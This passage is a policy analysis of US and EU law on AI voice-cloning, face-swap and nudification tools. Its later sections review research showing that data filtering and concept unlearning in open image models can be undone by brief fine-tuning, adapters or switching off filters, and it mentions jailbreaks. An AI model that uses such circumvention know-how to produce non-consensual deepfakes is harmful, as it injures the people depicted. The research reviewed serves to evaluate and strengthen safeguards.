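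Minnesota state senator Erin Maye Quade proposed a way round this problem in a 2025 nudification bill. As introduced, the bill applied to anyone who owned or controlled a website, app or program and let users digitally undress identifiable people with it, whatever the tool was designed for. The penalty could reach $500,000 for each unlawful use. This rule would cover a general image editor like Grok's, but it suits hosted services much better than open weights, because it would be difficult to prove that the developer of a downloaded model "let" a stranger use it.

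### The FTC's proposal on the means of impersonation

None of these laws would do much for a father who receives a fraudulent call in his daughter's voice. A rule proposed by the FTC might have helped. In February 2024 the FTC adopted a ban on impersonating governments and businesses and, on the same day, proposed extending it to impersonating individuals. The proposal would also have made it unlawful to provide goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone would use them for such impersonation. The FTC gave the example of an AI platform that creates images, video or text.

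This was a knowledge test, not a purpose test. A company that sold a general voice-cloning service could have broken the rule by continuing to serve a customer it had good reason to suspect of fraud, even if most of its customers were honest, or if the recording went to one person by telephone and was never made public.

The rule's effect on open weights would have depended on how specific a developer's knowledge had to be. The developer of an open model never learns who the fraudsters are, but every developer of a cloning model has reason to know that some people will use it for fraud. If that general knowledge had been enough, the rule would have amounted to a ban on releasing cloning models with open weights, but if the FTC had needed to show knowledge of a particular user, the rule would have covered hosted services and almost no open releases. The FTC took public comments until the end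 of April 2024 but had not adopted the proposal when the administration changed in January 2025.

### Four releases under the tests

The table shows how the tests differ in concrete cases, assuming that nobody whose voice or face the tool copies has given permission.

| Release | NO FAKES bill | ELVIS Act | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general voice-cloning model | Not covered | Covered only on the wider reading | Covered if general knowledge of fraud is enough |
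| A face-swap toolkit | Not covered | Covered only on the wider reading | As for voice cloning, where fraudsters use it in video calls |
| An adapter of one named singer | Covered | Covered | Covered if the uploader has reason to expect fraud |
| A general model advertised with celebrity clones | Covered through its promotion | Uncertain | The advertising would help to prove knowledge |

The federal bill would not make the developer of a general voice-cloning model, such as the cloning variants of Qwen3-TTS, liable for releasing it, even though the model's function is to copy strangers' voices. The developer could advertise that the model clones any voice from three seconds of audio, because "any voice" does not identify a particular person. The bill would treat the model the same whether the developer had built in a check for the speaker's consent or removed one.

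The developer of the face-swap toolkit may know that much of its audience wants sexual deepfakes. Under the federal bill, that knowledge makes no difference if the toolkit works on any face. The result could change if the developer included a library of ready-made celebrity faces. The developer would be liable for the library, because it would consist of tools for copying specifically identified people, but the rest of the toolkit would probably remain lawful.

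The clause works best for the adapter of one singer. Its maker chose the target, its name usually reveals who that is, and its only use is to produce that person's likeness. The bill protects everyone, so a schoolteacher has the same claim as a celebrity if someone publishes an adapter of her. Her main difficulty would be finding the adapter, since the subpoena in the bill as introduced could help her identify the uploader. She would also have to keep watching the site, because the duty to match fingerprints after a notice applies to copies of a replica, not to copies of a tool. Another user could upload the same adapter the next day, and she would need to send a new notice.

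Careless promotion can expose the supplier of a general model to liability. Suppose a developer advertises an ordinary voice-cloning model as able to sing exactly like a named star, without her permission. The advertisement probably brings the whole model under the clause, although its weights are the same as those of a lawful competitor. The developer also can no longer rely on the safe harbour if the star sues him over replicas that users have published.

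Advertising by others counts only if they act in concert with the supplier and with its knowledge. The musicians suing Suno allege that it encouraged paid marketing partners to advertise that users could invoke musicians by name. The promotion condition covers this kind of arrangement if claimants can prove it. An independent fan who posts a tutorial on cloning a star's voice would not make the developer liable.

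### Objections to the bill and the case for it

The NO FAKES bill's safe harbour protects tools that are merely capable of making replicas. In *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (2026), Inserra, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the bill would make it illegal to build a tool capable of producing an unauthorised likeness, which the text does not support. Elsewhere in the article, Inserra refers more accurately to tools "primarily designed" for the purpose.

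Inserra's example of a tool that animates old photographs is more persuasive. He fears that anyone who appeared in one of the photographs could file a notice and have the tool shut down. The developer should win in court, because the tool copies whoever is in the picture. But the dispute might never get that far, because an app store that had registered to receive notices would be safe from liability if it removed the tool and would take a legal risk by keeping it. The bill punishes knowingly false notices, which may deter some people, but not someone who sincerely misreads "specifically identified". A small developer could therefore lose distribution for a lawful product.

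Inserra also expects open-source projects to suffer most, because they can least afford to comply. The fingerprinting clause would not oblige open-source developers to build tracking or filtering into their models, as some have feared, because it applies to sites that mainly carry users' uploads and to some music services. Inserra describes it as a duty to filter "all other current and future content" with the replica, but it does not cover current content, since copies already on a site need their own notices. A site that distributes models could have this duty for the images and recordings its users post. Open-source developers could then be affected indirectly if the site became more cautious or charged more.

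Digital-rights groups have a stronger objection on satire. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned senators in June 2026 that the bill would make it easier to suppress "commentary, satire and other lawful speech", according to Complete Music Update (2026). The bill has exceptions for satirical and news uses of replicas, but no separate exception for tools. The committee narrowed the wording from replicas "produced or used" for these purposes to replicas "used" for them. A programmer who publishes a voice model of a president for comedians could argue that the law authorises satire, so her tool is not designed for unauthorised replicas. But her defence would depend on recordings that other people have not yet made. The Foundation has also warned that the clause would give rights holders a veto over new technology. The safe harbour addresses that complaint for general tools, but not for a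 satirical model of one politician.

Supporters point to a gap in existing law. Fowler and Fowler (2025), in *Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections*, argue that under the older framework anyone could release new songs in an imitation of a famous singer's voice without legal consequences. The RIAA, which represents American record companies, calls the bill a "measured, vetted approach" that allows American AI companies to compete globally. A tool clause also saves victims work. If a host removes an adapter of a singer before many people download it, she doesn't have to report each recording they would have made with it.

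The range of the bill's supporters also suggests that the clause is narrow. OpenAI backed an earlier version alongside Disney, Universal Music and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). A company that makes general models could accept the clause more easily because it does not cover them. The bill would give performers a claim against the makers of dedicated clones, while explicitly protecting developers from claims over what their users publish.

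### What the purpose test leaves out

The purpose test could affect a substantial share of image models. Most of the 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai would probably have met the design condition, unless the people depicted had agreed. But the test would not apply to the developers of the base models, such as Black Forest Labs and Alibaba, because they did not choose whom to depict.

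The base model matters because adapters are easy to replace. Someone who can no longer find an adapter of a particular woman can train one at home. If he keeps it to himself, he has not made a tool available to the public, and the NO FAKES bill does not apply to the adapter. Removing published adapters would still stop people who lack the skill or patience to make their own, but they would need little skill if app makers built the training step into a simple program. Such a program would also be a general tool, as long as its maker did not promote it for copying particular people.

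The clause would cover almost no voice cloning. Users can copy a new voice without making or publishing an adapter, so the only file in circulation is the general model, which the federal bill protects. The clause would affect dedicated singer models and careless advertisements but have little effect on telephone fraud.

A purpose test also gives developers of general models no reason to add safeguards. A company that removes sexual images from its training data, tests its model for abuse and withholds the cloning component has the same protection as one that does none of these things. The EU's approach to sexual deepfakes is wider, and missing safeguards can themselves make a system unlawful. The NO FAKES Act could make it harder for American states to take a similar approach. For replicas in expressive works, it would override state claims that did not exist on 2 January 2025, although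 the bill as introduced made exceptions for sexually explicit and election-related replicas. For example, a state might be unable to require consent checks in music-cloning models.

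## The EU rule requiring safeguards against sexual deepfakes

The European Union already makes some suppliers liable for missing safeguards, but only where the result is sexual. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited supplying systems that make intimate deepfakes or child abuse material. A supplier can break this rule without intending its system to make either, if the system lacks safeguards. The rule covers general image editors and face-swap tools that the NO FAKES bill would protect, but it may not cover a developer who publishes only a model's weights.

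### Intended purpose and missing safeguards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices. Point (ba) concerns realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The person must have explicitly consented to that particular generation or manipulation, so agreeing to a photograph is not consent to a nude version of it. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material and does not require an identifiable child, so it also covers systems that produce realistic images of children who do not exist.

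Under paragraph 1a, a supplier breaks these prohibitions only in certain cases. One is when a system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, as with an app advertised as a way to undress people in images. The Act defines intended purpose by what the supplier states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This test is much like the purpose tests in other laws.

The other case concerns systems built for something else. An authority must then show that all of these conditions are true:

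- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user functions make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can get that outcome without "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

The word "reproducible" presumably excludes rare accidents, such as a single nude in thousands of attempts. The rule extends to general tools such as Grok's image editor, which are hard to cover with a test based on a tool's purpose.

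The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A nudify business with yearly sales of €500,000 could therefore be fined at most €35,000, although an authority could also order it to withdraw the product.

Article 5 also prohibits using a system to make such material, but this part applies only to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who makes an intimate deepfake of a classmate at home may commit a crime under national law but does not breach article 5. The rule can therefore reduce private misuse only through its effect on suppliers.

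### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describes the safeguards in more detail. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law, but a recital cannot override an article. The European Union lists measures that suppliers could take, and most of them depend on the supplier running the system:

| Measure | On a hosted service | Once the weights are public |
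|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning and refusal training | Built into the model | Built into every copy, until someone fine-tunes the model to undo them |
| Prompt guardrails, output controls and content filters | The operator runs them on every request | The user can leave them out |
| Usage restrictions | The operator can close accounts | Licence terms that nobody can check in private |
| Abuse detection | The operator can search its logs | The developer has no logs |
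| Notice and action | The operator can change the service after a complaint | The developer can publish a new version and ask hosts to delete the old one |

According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. The state of the art could mean what developers commonly do or the best that anyone knows how to do. These differ greatly for open models, because many developers add few protections. But the word "demonstrably" should stop a developer from relying on common practice alone, since a company that copied its competitors' ineffective filter could not show that it worked.

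The recital also sets a weaker standard than the article. A safeguard that halves the number of successful attempts may "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood in some cases, but it does not reliably prevent the outcome. If a court had to choose between the two, it would follow the article.

Under the recital, developers should also anticipate circumvention that is reasonably foreseeable and does not need significant technical modification. A new open release whose only barrier was a removable filter, like Stable Diffusion's, would therefore very probably fail the test, because its developer could foresee that people would switch the filter off, which takes little skill.

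The rule includes one explicit concession for open releases. When people circumvent a safeguard, the supplier only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A developer who cannot recall a model could presumably comply by publishing a repaired version, warning users and asking hosts to remove the old one. Without the concession, almost every open-weight model would become unlawful as soon as somebody misused it, because article 5 requires safeguards that both prevent and correct misuse.

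On the more persuasive reading, an open release needs stronger protection inside the weights than a hosted service does, because a developer who gives up the power to correct mistakes has more reason to prevent them. Developers might argue that the allowance for correcting open-source releases should also apply to prevention, since the recital also says preventive measures should be "reasonable for the specific AI system". But lawmakers mentioned open-source releases only in the sentence on correction.

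### Whether a bare model is an "AI system"

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits supplying certain AI *systems*, and the Act treats models separately. Under recital 97 of the original Act, a model is not a system on its own but becomes part of one when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". A developer who publishes model weights could therefore argue that it has supplied a component, and that the prohibition applies to whoever turns it into a usable product.

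The amending regulation further supports this argument. It also adds an article on correcting bias, which applies to providers of "other AI systems and models". Lawmakers evidently knew how to include models when they wanted to, and they did not do so in article 5.

Supporters of a wider reading, in which weights alone count as a system, can point to recital 12, whose open-source concession makes little sense unless the rule covers some open releases. Data cleaning and refusal training are also jobs for a model's developer, and paragraph 1a refers to a system's training and architecture. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from most of its requirements, but not from article 5. These points do not prove the wider reading, because developers also release complete open-source programs with an interface, and the rule could cover only those.

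The narrower reading is stronger when a release contains only model weights, but few do. Developers usually add code that turns a prompt into an image, and many provide a demonstration page. A face-swap toolkit with buttons for choosing a source and a target is clearly a system. A model that comes with a short script is a borderline case, because the script lets a user generate an image but is hardly a user interface in the ordinary sense.

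If weights alone are exempt, a developer could avoid the rule by releasing them without the interface and any filter it contained. Users would then load the weights into a general program made by someone else. Nobody would have supplied the complete system, and a person who assembled it at home would not count as a deployer. A court might resist this argument because accepting it would defeat much of the rule's purpose, but the wording makes it a serious one.

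The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models include no specific requirement to prevent sexual deepfakes. They cover documentation, copyright and, for the largest models, systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A large image generator may count as a general-purpose model, but a voice-cloning or face-swap model probably does not, because it does only one kind of task.

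### Adapters as technical modifications

Even if an open image generator is a system, its developer is responsible only for outcomes users can produce without significant technical modification. Suppose a model can generate nudes but cannot reproduce a particular schoolteacher's likeness. One person trains an adapter on her photographs and uploads it. Another downloads the adapter, loads it into the model and requests a nude picture of her.

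The developer would argue that using the adapter is a significant modification, because it adds trained weights that the developer never saw and the model could not depict the teacher without them. Adapters exist for a great many people and subjects, so the phrase would give developers almost no protection if they were responsible for every adapter.

A victim's lawyer would reply that the user only downloaded a small adapter file and selected it from a menu. Training the adapter took only a little more work. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other systems, and a company that releases an image generator knows that people will make adapters for it.

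The disagreement depends on whether "significant" refers to the effort involved or to the change in what the model can do. Loading an adapter takes trivial effort, and training one is not much harder, but an adapter that teaches the model a new face significantly changes what it can do. EU product law usually judges a change by its effect, which favours developers. However, lawmakers added the word "technical" and did not use the Act's existing term, "substantial modification", so they may have had effort in mind.

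The question about adapters matters less for other kinds of model. An image editor accepts a photograph of the teacher, and a face-swap model needs only a picture of her face, so neither requires an adapter. The rule also covers child abuse material that depicts no identifiable person. A general image generator that had learned from explicit pictures could produce such material without an adapter, and its developer would need safeguards against that however the courts rule on adapters.

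### Face swaps on existing videos

Paragraph 1b creates a difficulty for face swaps that its drafters probably did not intend. Under this paragraph, manipulating material does not count if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity. Putting a colleague's face on a performer in a pornographic video does neither, because it changes only the identity of the person shown.

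A face-swap developer could therefore claim that its tool does not "manipulate" intimate material, but the claim should fail because Article 5 also covers systems that *generate* such material. The finished video is new material showing the colleague in an act she never took part in. The recital's examples of harmless manipulation are changing the background, adding text and improving contrast, none of which changes the person depicted. It would also be strange to prohibit undressing tools but permit face-swapping, the technique used to make the earliest sexual deepfakes.

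If the claim fails, a face-swap toolkit with no safeguard is in a weak position, because sexual use is foreseeable and doesn't require modifying the toolkit. A toolkit could detect nudity in the target video and refuse to continue. But a private user could remove that check too, so the developer would need to build the refusal into the model.

### Responsibility after someone alters a model

According to Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version, which counts as a new development. Article 5 of the AI Act contains no express rule to that effect, and article 25, the Act's explicit provision on the transfer of responsibility, concerns high-risk systems. But the same result follows from the Act's definition of a provider, which includes anyone who develops a system and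 places it on the market under their own name.

This protects a developer that trained its model without explicit images if someone else spent days restoring the capability, because the modifier is then the provider of the sexual version. It does not protect a developer whose safeguard users can remove in a minute, because that developer's own release already failed the test.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set a much higher threshold. As a rule of thumb, a modifier becomes the provider of a new *model* only if the changes used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Hobbyists use far less than that to train an adapter. Someone who uploads an undressing adapter can therefore fall outside the model rules, and if an adapter is not a system either, article 5 may not apply.

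Many uploaders can also argue that their releases were not commercial. Under the Act, a product reaches the EU market when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Alibaba or Black Forest Labs would struggle to deny that their free releases are part of a business, but a student who posts an adapter for fun has a better case.

Old models raise a similar problem. "Placing on the market" means making a system available for the first time, which Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion in 2022. Companies had until 2 December to adapt existing systems, which suggests that lawmakers expected hosted services to change. Developers cannot adapt weights that are already on private computers.

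### Voices and other limits

The rule covers audio, and recital 12 mentions a person's voice when it explains what makes a depiction realistic. An unmodified voice-cloning model that speaks any text in any voice could produce sexual audio of a real woman from a three-second recording of her voice. It is uncertain which recordings count as showing someone "engaged in sexually explicit activities". A faked recording of sex probably counts, but a cloned voice reading an explicit story may not.

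The prohibition does not restrict non-sexual voice cloning, including for fraudulent calls or fake endorsements. A cloning model that refused sexual text but copied any stranger's voice on request would comply. Checking that the speaker had consented would protect people against all of these abuses, but the rule requires consent measures only for systems intended to make intimate material. The Act's separate duty to mark AI-generated output does apply to cloned speech.

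The recital also excludes cartoons, works that do not depict an identifiable person, and partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. Clothes-fitting apps and medical imaging are outside the prohibition if they expose no intimate parts or if the customer or patient has consented, and doctors may treat patients who cannot consent. Only the person has to look realistic, so a credible nude of a politician standing on the moon would still count.

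### How the text came about

The ban on sexual deepfakes was a late addition to the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its deadlines. The original proposal contained no such ban. After the Grok episode, members of the European Parliament campaigned for one, and Spain proposed one in the Council, where the member states negotiate.

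The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects other governments' reactions from February. Belgium supported the aim because it would protect people before harm occurred, but did not want it to delay the rest of the package. Ireland also supported a ban but wanted it drafted carefully to avoid unintended effects. Slovenia backed Spain and warned against duplicating existing EU law. Finland opposed adding new prohibitions because they would complicate the process and leave companies less time to prepare. Its objection concerned timing and predictability, and did not address whether such systems should be lawful.

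Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, led Parliament's work on it, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval at the end of June. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

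In April, during the negotiations, the German organisation AlgorithmWatch warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others, Koever reports. It feared this would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. In June AlgorithmWatch joined eight other groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, in a statement published by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi). The statement, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), urged Parliament to reject the whole package and argued that a developer should not be liable simply because others can jailbreak, adapt or misuse a general system.

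The final text grants this only in part. A developer is not responsible for significant adaptations but must anticipate foreseeable jailbreaks, meaning prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. This seems reasonable because jailbreaks spread quickly and need no technical skill, so a developer who could ignore them would have little reason to make safeguards robust.

The groups' concern about lawful sexual expression is harder to answer. They predict that the rule will encourage excessive filtering and affect sex workers, health information and consensual adult material. An open-weight developer cannot check whether the person in a picture has agreed, so its safest course is to prevent the model from generating nudity. An adult performer who wants to make explicit images of herself would then need a hosted service that could verify her identity, and she may have good reasons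 not to give a company her documents. The rule could therefore remove the private tools she would use to make images that it does not prohibit.

EDRi also objected that the AI Act already has an annual procedure for reviewing prohibitions, with more room for consultation. Following that procedure would have delayed the rule by several months while nudify tools remained available, but lawmakers might have used the time to define "significant technical modification", the phrase that determines how much protection open developers get.

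Other critics thought the ban too narrow. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, asked for it to cover both the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which link to nudify tools from pages about particular people. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 who appeared in sexual deepfakes or were associated with them, in some cases only weakly, such as through old search results for pages that no longer exist. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and 22 had pages on gateway sites. A gateway site supplies no AI system itself, so article 5 does not obviously apply to it.

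### The first days of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that one company or group has built on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside very large platforms and search engines. Grok on X fits both descriptions. National authorities supervise most other systems, including an app that a small company has built on another developer's open model. Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI Act work, according to Koever. Victims and organisations can also complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

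The Commission acted on the first day, but under the Digital Services Act. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudify apps. This is a sensible way to reach casual users quickly, because they mainly find such tools through app stores and search engines.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the biggest nudify sites were still online on the day the rule took effect, and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. One day is too short to judge the rule. The more lasting problem is that outsiders cannot verify these sites' safeguards, and operators can change them between tests. Open weights are easier to inspect because an authority can download a model and measure how often it produces prohibited material, and the developer cannot alter that copy. Recital 13 allows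 such testing even for child abuse material, if the tester has a defence under national law.

The Commission also published draft guidelines on the prohibition on 2 December and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The final version will influence how national authorities treat adapters and bare models. But the Commission describes its existing guidelines on article 5 as non-binding and says that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Developers may therefore have to wait for a court case to learn whether weights alone count as a system.

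### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Fines go to the state, so victims must seek compensation under other laws. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, expressly including software, without requiring the victim to prove fault. People who have never used the software can claim, and a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because someone else's act contributed to the harm.

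A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When a product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm suffered, courts presume that it is defective. A victim could argue that article 5 is such a rule, and that an image editor without adequate safeguards is therefore defective. Developers would answer that article 5 is a market prohibition, not a safety standard. No court has had to decide this question.

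The directive covers only death, physical injury, damage to property, loss of data and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. A woman who develops depression after an intimate deepfake circulates could claim under the directive for the illness, but not for the humiliation or the invasion of privacy. A family that sends money to a fraudster using a cloned voice has suffered a purely economic loss, which the directive does not cover. In either case, the victim would also have to show which model produced the fake, and usually cannot.

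Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, because lawmakers did not want to discourage volunteers and researchers. Companies often build such software into their own products, and they remain liable for the finished product, including any defect in the free component. An app maker who builds a paid service on an open undressing model would therefore be liable, but the hobbyist who published the model would not.

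The exemption is narrower than developers of open weights may think. Downloadable software is not necessarily free and open-source, and some developers forbid commercial use of their weights. Someone who charges for a model, or takes users' personal data in exchange, supplies it commercially. It is harder to classify a release when a large company gives a model away under a permissive licence and earns money from related services. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing, and a popular free video model may bring it customers. If courts treat such releases as commercial, the directive will apply to the few companies whose base models matter most. Otherwise, the only suppliers left to sue will often be small app makers with little money.

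## Removing a capability from image and video models before release

Anyone who downloads a model can discard its filters, so a developer who wants to meet a standard like the EU's has to build the protection into the weights. Developers of image and video models can do this by removing sexual images and pictures of identifiable people from the training data, making a finished model unlearn a concept, or training it to resist relearning. Fine-tuning can undo all of these measures, so their value depends on how much work that takes.

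Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, offer a way to measure that work. Let *t*₁ be the time someone needs to alter the model, *t*₂ the time needed to make and check one image, and *Q* the number of attempts that gives a 95 per cent chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, then *Q* is the smallest *n* for which

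1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95.

The total time is *t*₁ + *t*₂*Q*, and a developer could call the model secure if this exceeds a very long period, such as 20 years. Users of a hosted service usually cannot alter the model, so its operator mainly has to make *Q* large. The developer of an open model has to make *t*₁ large, ideally as long as it takes to train a new model from scratch. With existing methods, *t*₁ is less than an hour on cheaply rented hardware.

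### Filtering the training data

Image generators learn from millions or billions of captioned pictures. A developer can filter these by running a classifier that scores each picture for explicit content, then deleting those that score above a threshold. A model trained on the rest has seen few examples of nudity, so it is worse at drawing it. A strict threshold need not remove much data. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used a threshold that the researchers considered conservative and kept more than 90 per cent of a public image set.

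Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran the best controlled test of filtering. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux. The team trained the same image generator several times, varying the size of the training data and its share of unsafe pictures, including violence and self-harm as well as sexual content. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, nine in ten of them written to elicit unsafe images. At the largest scale, 16.6 per cent of the generated images were unsafe when the training data contained no unsafe pictures, and 26.4 per cent were unsafe when 9.6 per cent of the training pictures were. Sexual content and nudity in the output tracked the training data more closely than other categories did. Standard measures of image quality hardly changed.

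Filtering therefore reduces unsafe output but still leaves a lot of it. When the researchers deleted every picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, the share of generated images that were unsafe fell only to 13.6 per cent. They conclude that a model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe image. Training on real web pictures instead of AI-generated ones raised the figure to 23.1 per cent, which suggests that the main experiment overstates how well filtering would work for commercial developers.

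Later training also erodes the benefit, even if nobody intends it to. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers labelled safe. The unsafe share for the model trained on the cleanest data rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. That model was still safer than the one trained on the most contaminated data, but the gap between them shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

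Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from training data that includes adult sexual content, because a model that has learned both can combine them. Creţu and colleagues tested this approach, including against people who deliberately alter a model. They tried more than 20 automated ways of finding pictures of children. The best found 94 per cent, which would leave millions in a set of billions, and it wrongly flagged about a third of the pictures without children. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested the filtered models with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Someone who only typed prompts needed at most 12 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of producing such an image. After brief fine-tuning, the filtered models needed about as few attempts as unfiltered ones.

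Better detectors would not solve this problem. The researchers imitated a perfect filter by testing a version of Stable Diffusion on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt produced the character before fine-tuning. Afterward, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. The researchers conclude that filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models". This is right about anyone willing to spend an hour fine-tuning, but too strong about people who might misuse a model and would never fine-tune one.

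Removing identifiable people has an even narrower effect. If a developer deletes pictures of celebrities from the training data, typing a famous name no longer produces a likeness, but this does little for private people, whom users add with an adapter anyway. Creţu and colleagues tested this with three young actors who became famous after the training data was collected. The models could not depict them by name but could after personalisation, and filtering made no significant difference to how recognisable the actors were.

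A developer could go further and delete every picture of a person from the training data. An earlier research team did this, and its model produced no people, which would make it useless for most customers. Milder filters have smaller side effects. In the experiments that filtered out pictures of children, one model had trouble drawing playgrounds, and the filtered models produced fewer young women when asked for a "woman" or "mother".

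Removing a capability before release does not help much with face-swap models. They work on existing videos, so they do not need to have learned what a naked body looks like. Removing their ability to copy identifiable faces would stop them from doing what they were built to do.

### The Stable Diffusion comparison

Stability AI tried filtering on a commercial scale with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It used a classifier to remove adult content from the training data, having trained the 1.x versions on that kind of content. The technical report on the next generation, SDXL, did not describe the explicit content in its training data. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that other people had built on each generation. The last column of the table is the count of sexual models divided by the ratio.

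| Generation | Sexual models on Civitai | Ratio of sexual to other models | Other models, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Searches for explicit images gave a similar picture, with 128 results for version 2.x and more than 179,000 for 1.x.

The raw counts may exaggerate the effect of filtering, because hardly anyone built anything on version 2.x. Version 1.x had about 200 times as many sexual models, but it also had about 81 times as many models of other kinds. The rest of the difference comes from the ratio of sexual models to others, which fell from 0.49 to 0.20, a factor of about 2.5. If the filter had nothing to do with the unpopularity of version 2.x, it reduced sexual use by a factor of about 2.5. If it caused all of the unpopularity, the factor is about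 200.

Forum comments suggest that the filter caused some of it. One user wrote that the version was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content", meaning sexual content. But users also complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists' styles, a different weakness. Version 2.x also had a new text encoder, the component that interprets prompts, and it came out only three months after its predecessor, when people had already begun building tools for 1.x. The filter was also incomplete, and Creţu and colleagues cite research showing that 2.x models could still produce explicit images. The true effect is probably well above 2.5 and well below 200.

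These figures also reflect where people worked, not how much abuse took place. Anyone disappointed by version 2.x could go back to 1.x. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the surge in sexual models built on SDXL that Stability AI had returned to training on explicit images. If so, the company appears to have done it for commercial reasons. A developer that filters voluntarily can lose users to one that does not, which is an argument for imposing the same duty on all competitors.

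### Wan's stated filter

Alibaba also says it filtered the data for Wan, the open video model people use most for explicit content. Its technical report says in one sentence that the company scored all the training data for inappropriate content and filtered it accordingly. The report doesn't give a threshold or the amount of data removed. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and received no reply.

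They conclude that the filter was not a strong safeguard. That is likely, but Wan's popularity alone does not prove it. Many of the sexual models on Civitai are adapters, which add what the base model lacks, so a well-filtered model of very high quality could attract them too. Stable Diffusion 2.x was also filtered, but it appealed to users much less than Wan did. To tell whether the filter was weak or users had undone a good one, a researcher would need to test Wan's original weights with the same prompts as other models, or see the filtering records.

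### Unlearning a concept after training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so many researchers alter a finished one instead. The developer supplies the model and some prompts or pictures representing the unwanted concept. A short round of further training, or a direct edit of the weights, then stops the model from producing that concept when prompted. Speech researchers use similar methods to remove individual speakers' voices.

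One common approach uses the way a diffusion model follows a prompt. At each step the model predicts the noise in an image, once with the prompt and once without it, and the difference between the two predictions shows where the prompt pulls the image. Developers can train the model to move the opposite way. If *ε*(*c*) is the original model's prediction for the unwanted concept and *ε*(∅) its prediction with no prompt, the new target is

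*ε*\* = *ε*(∅) − *λ*[*ε*(*c*) − *ε*(∅)],

where *λ* sets the strength of the push.

Choosing how strongly to unlearn a concept is difficult. According to *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025), aggressive unlearning damages unrelated concepts, while cautious unlearning leaves the target concept in the model.

More seriously, knowledge of the removed concept often stays in the weights. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on harmless, seemingly unrelated pictures could bring unlearned concepts back. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to make better landscapes could therefore restore a removed capability without knowing it. Deliberate relearning is even quicker. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) used a standard method to erase van Gogh's style, and the style returned within 100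 training steps. They write that, for someone who wanted the style back, the erased model was essentially equivalent to an ordinary one.

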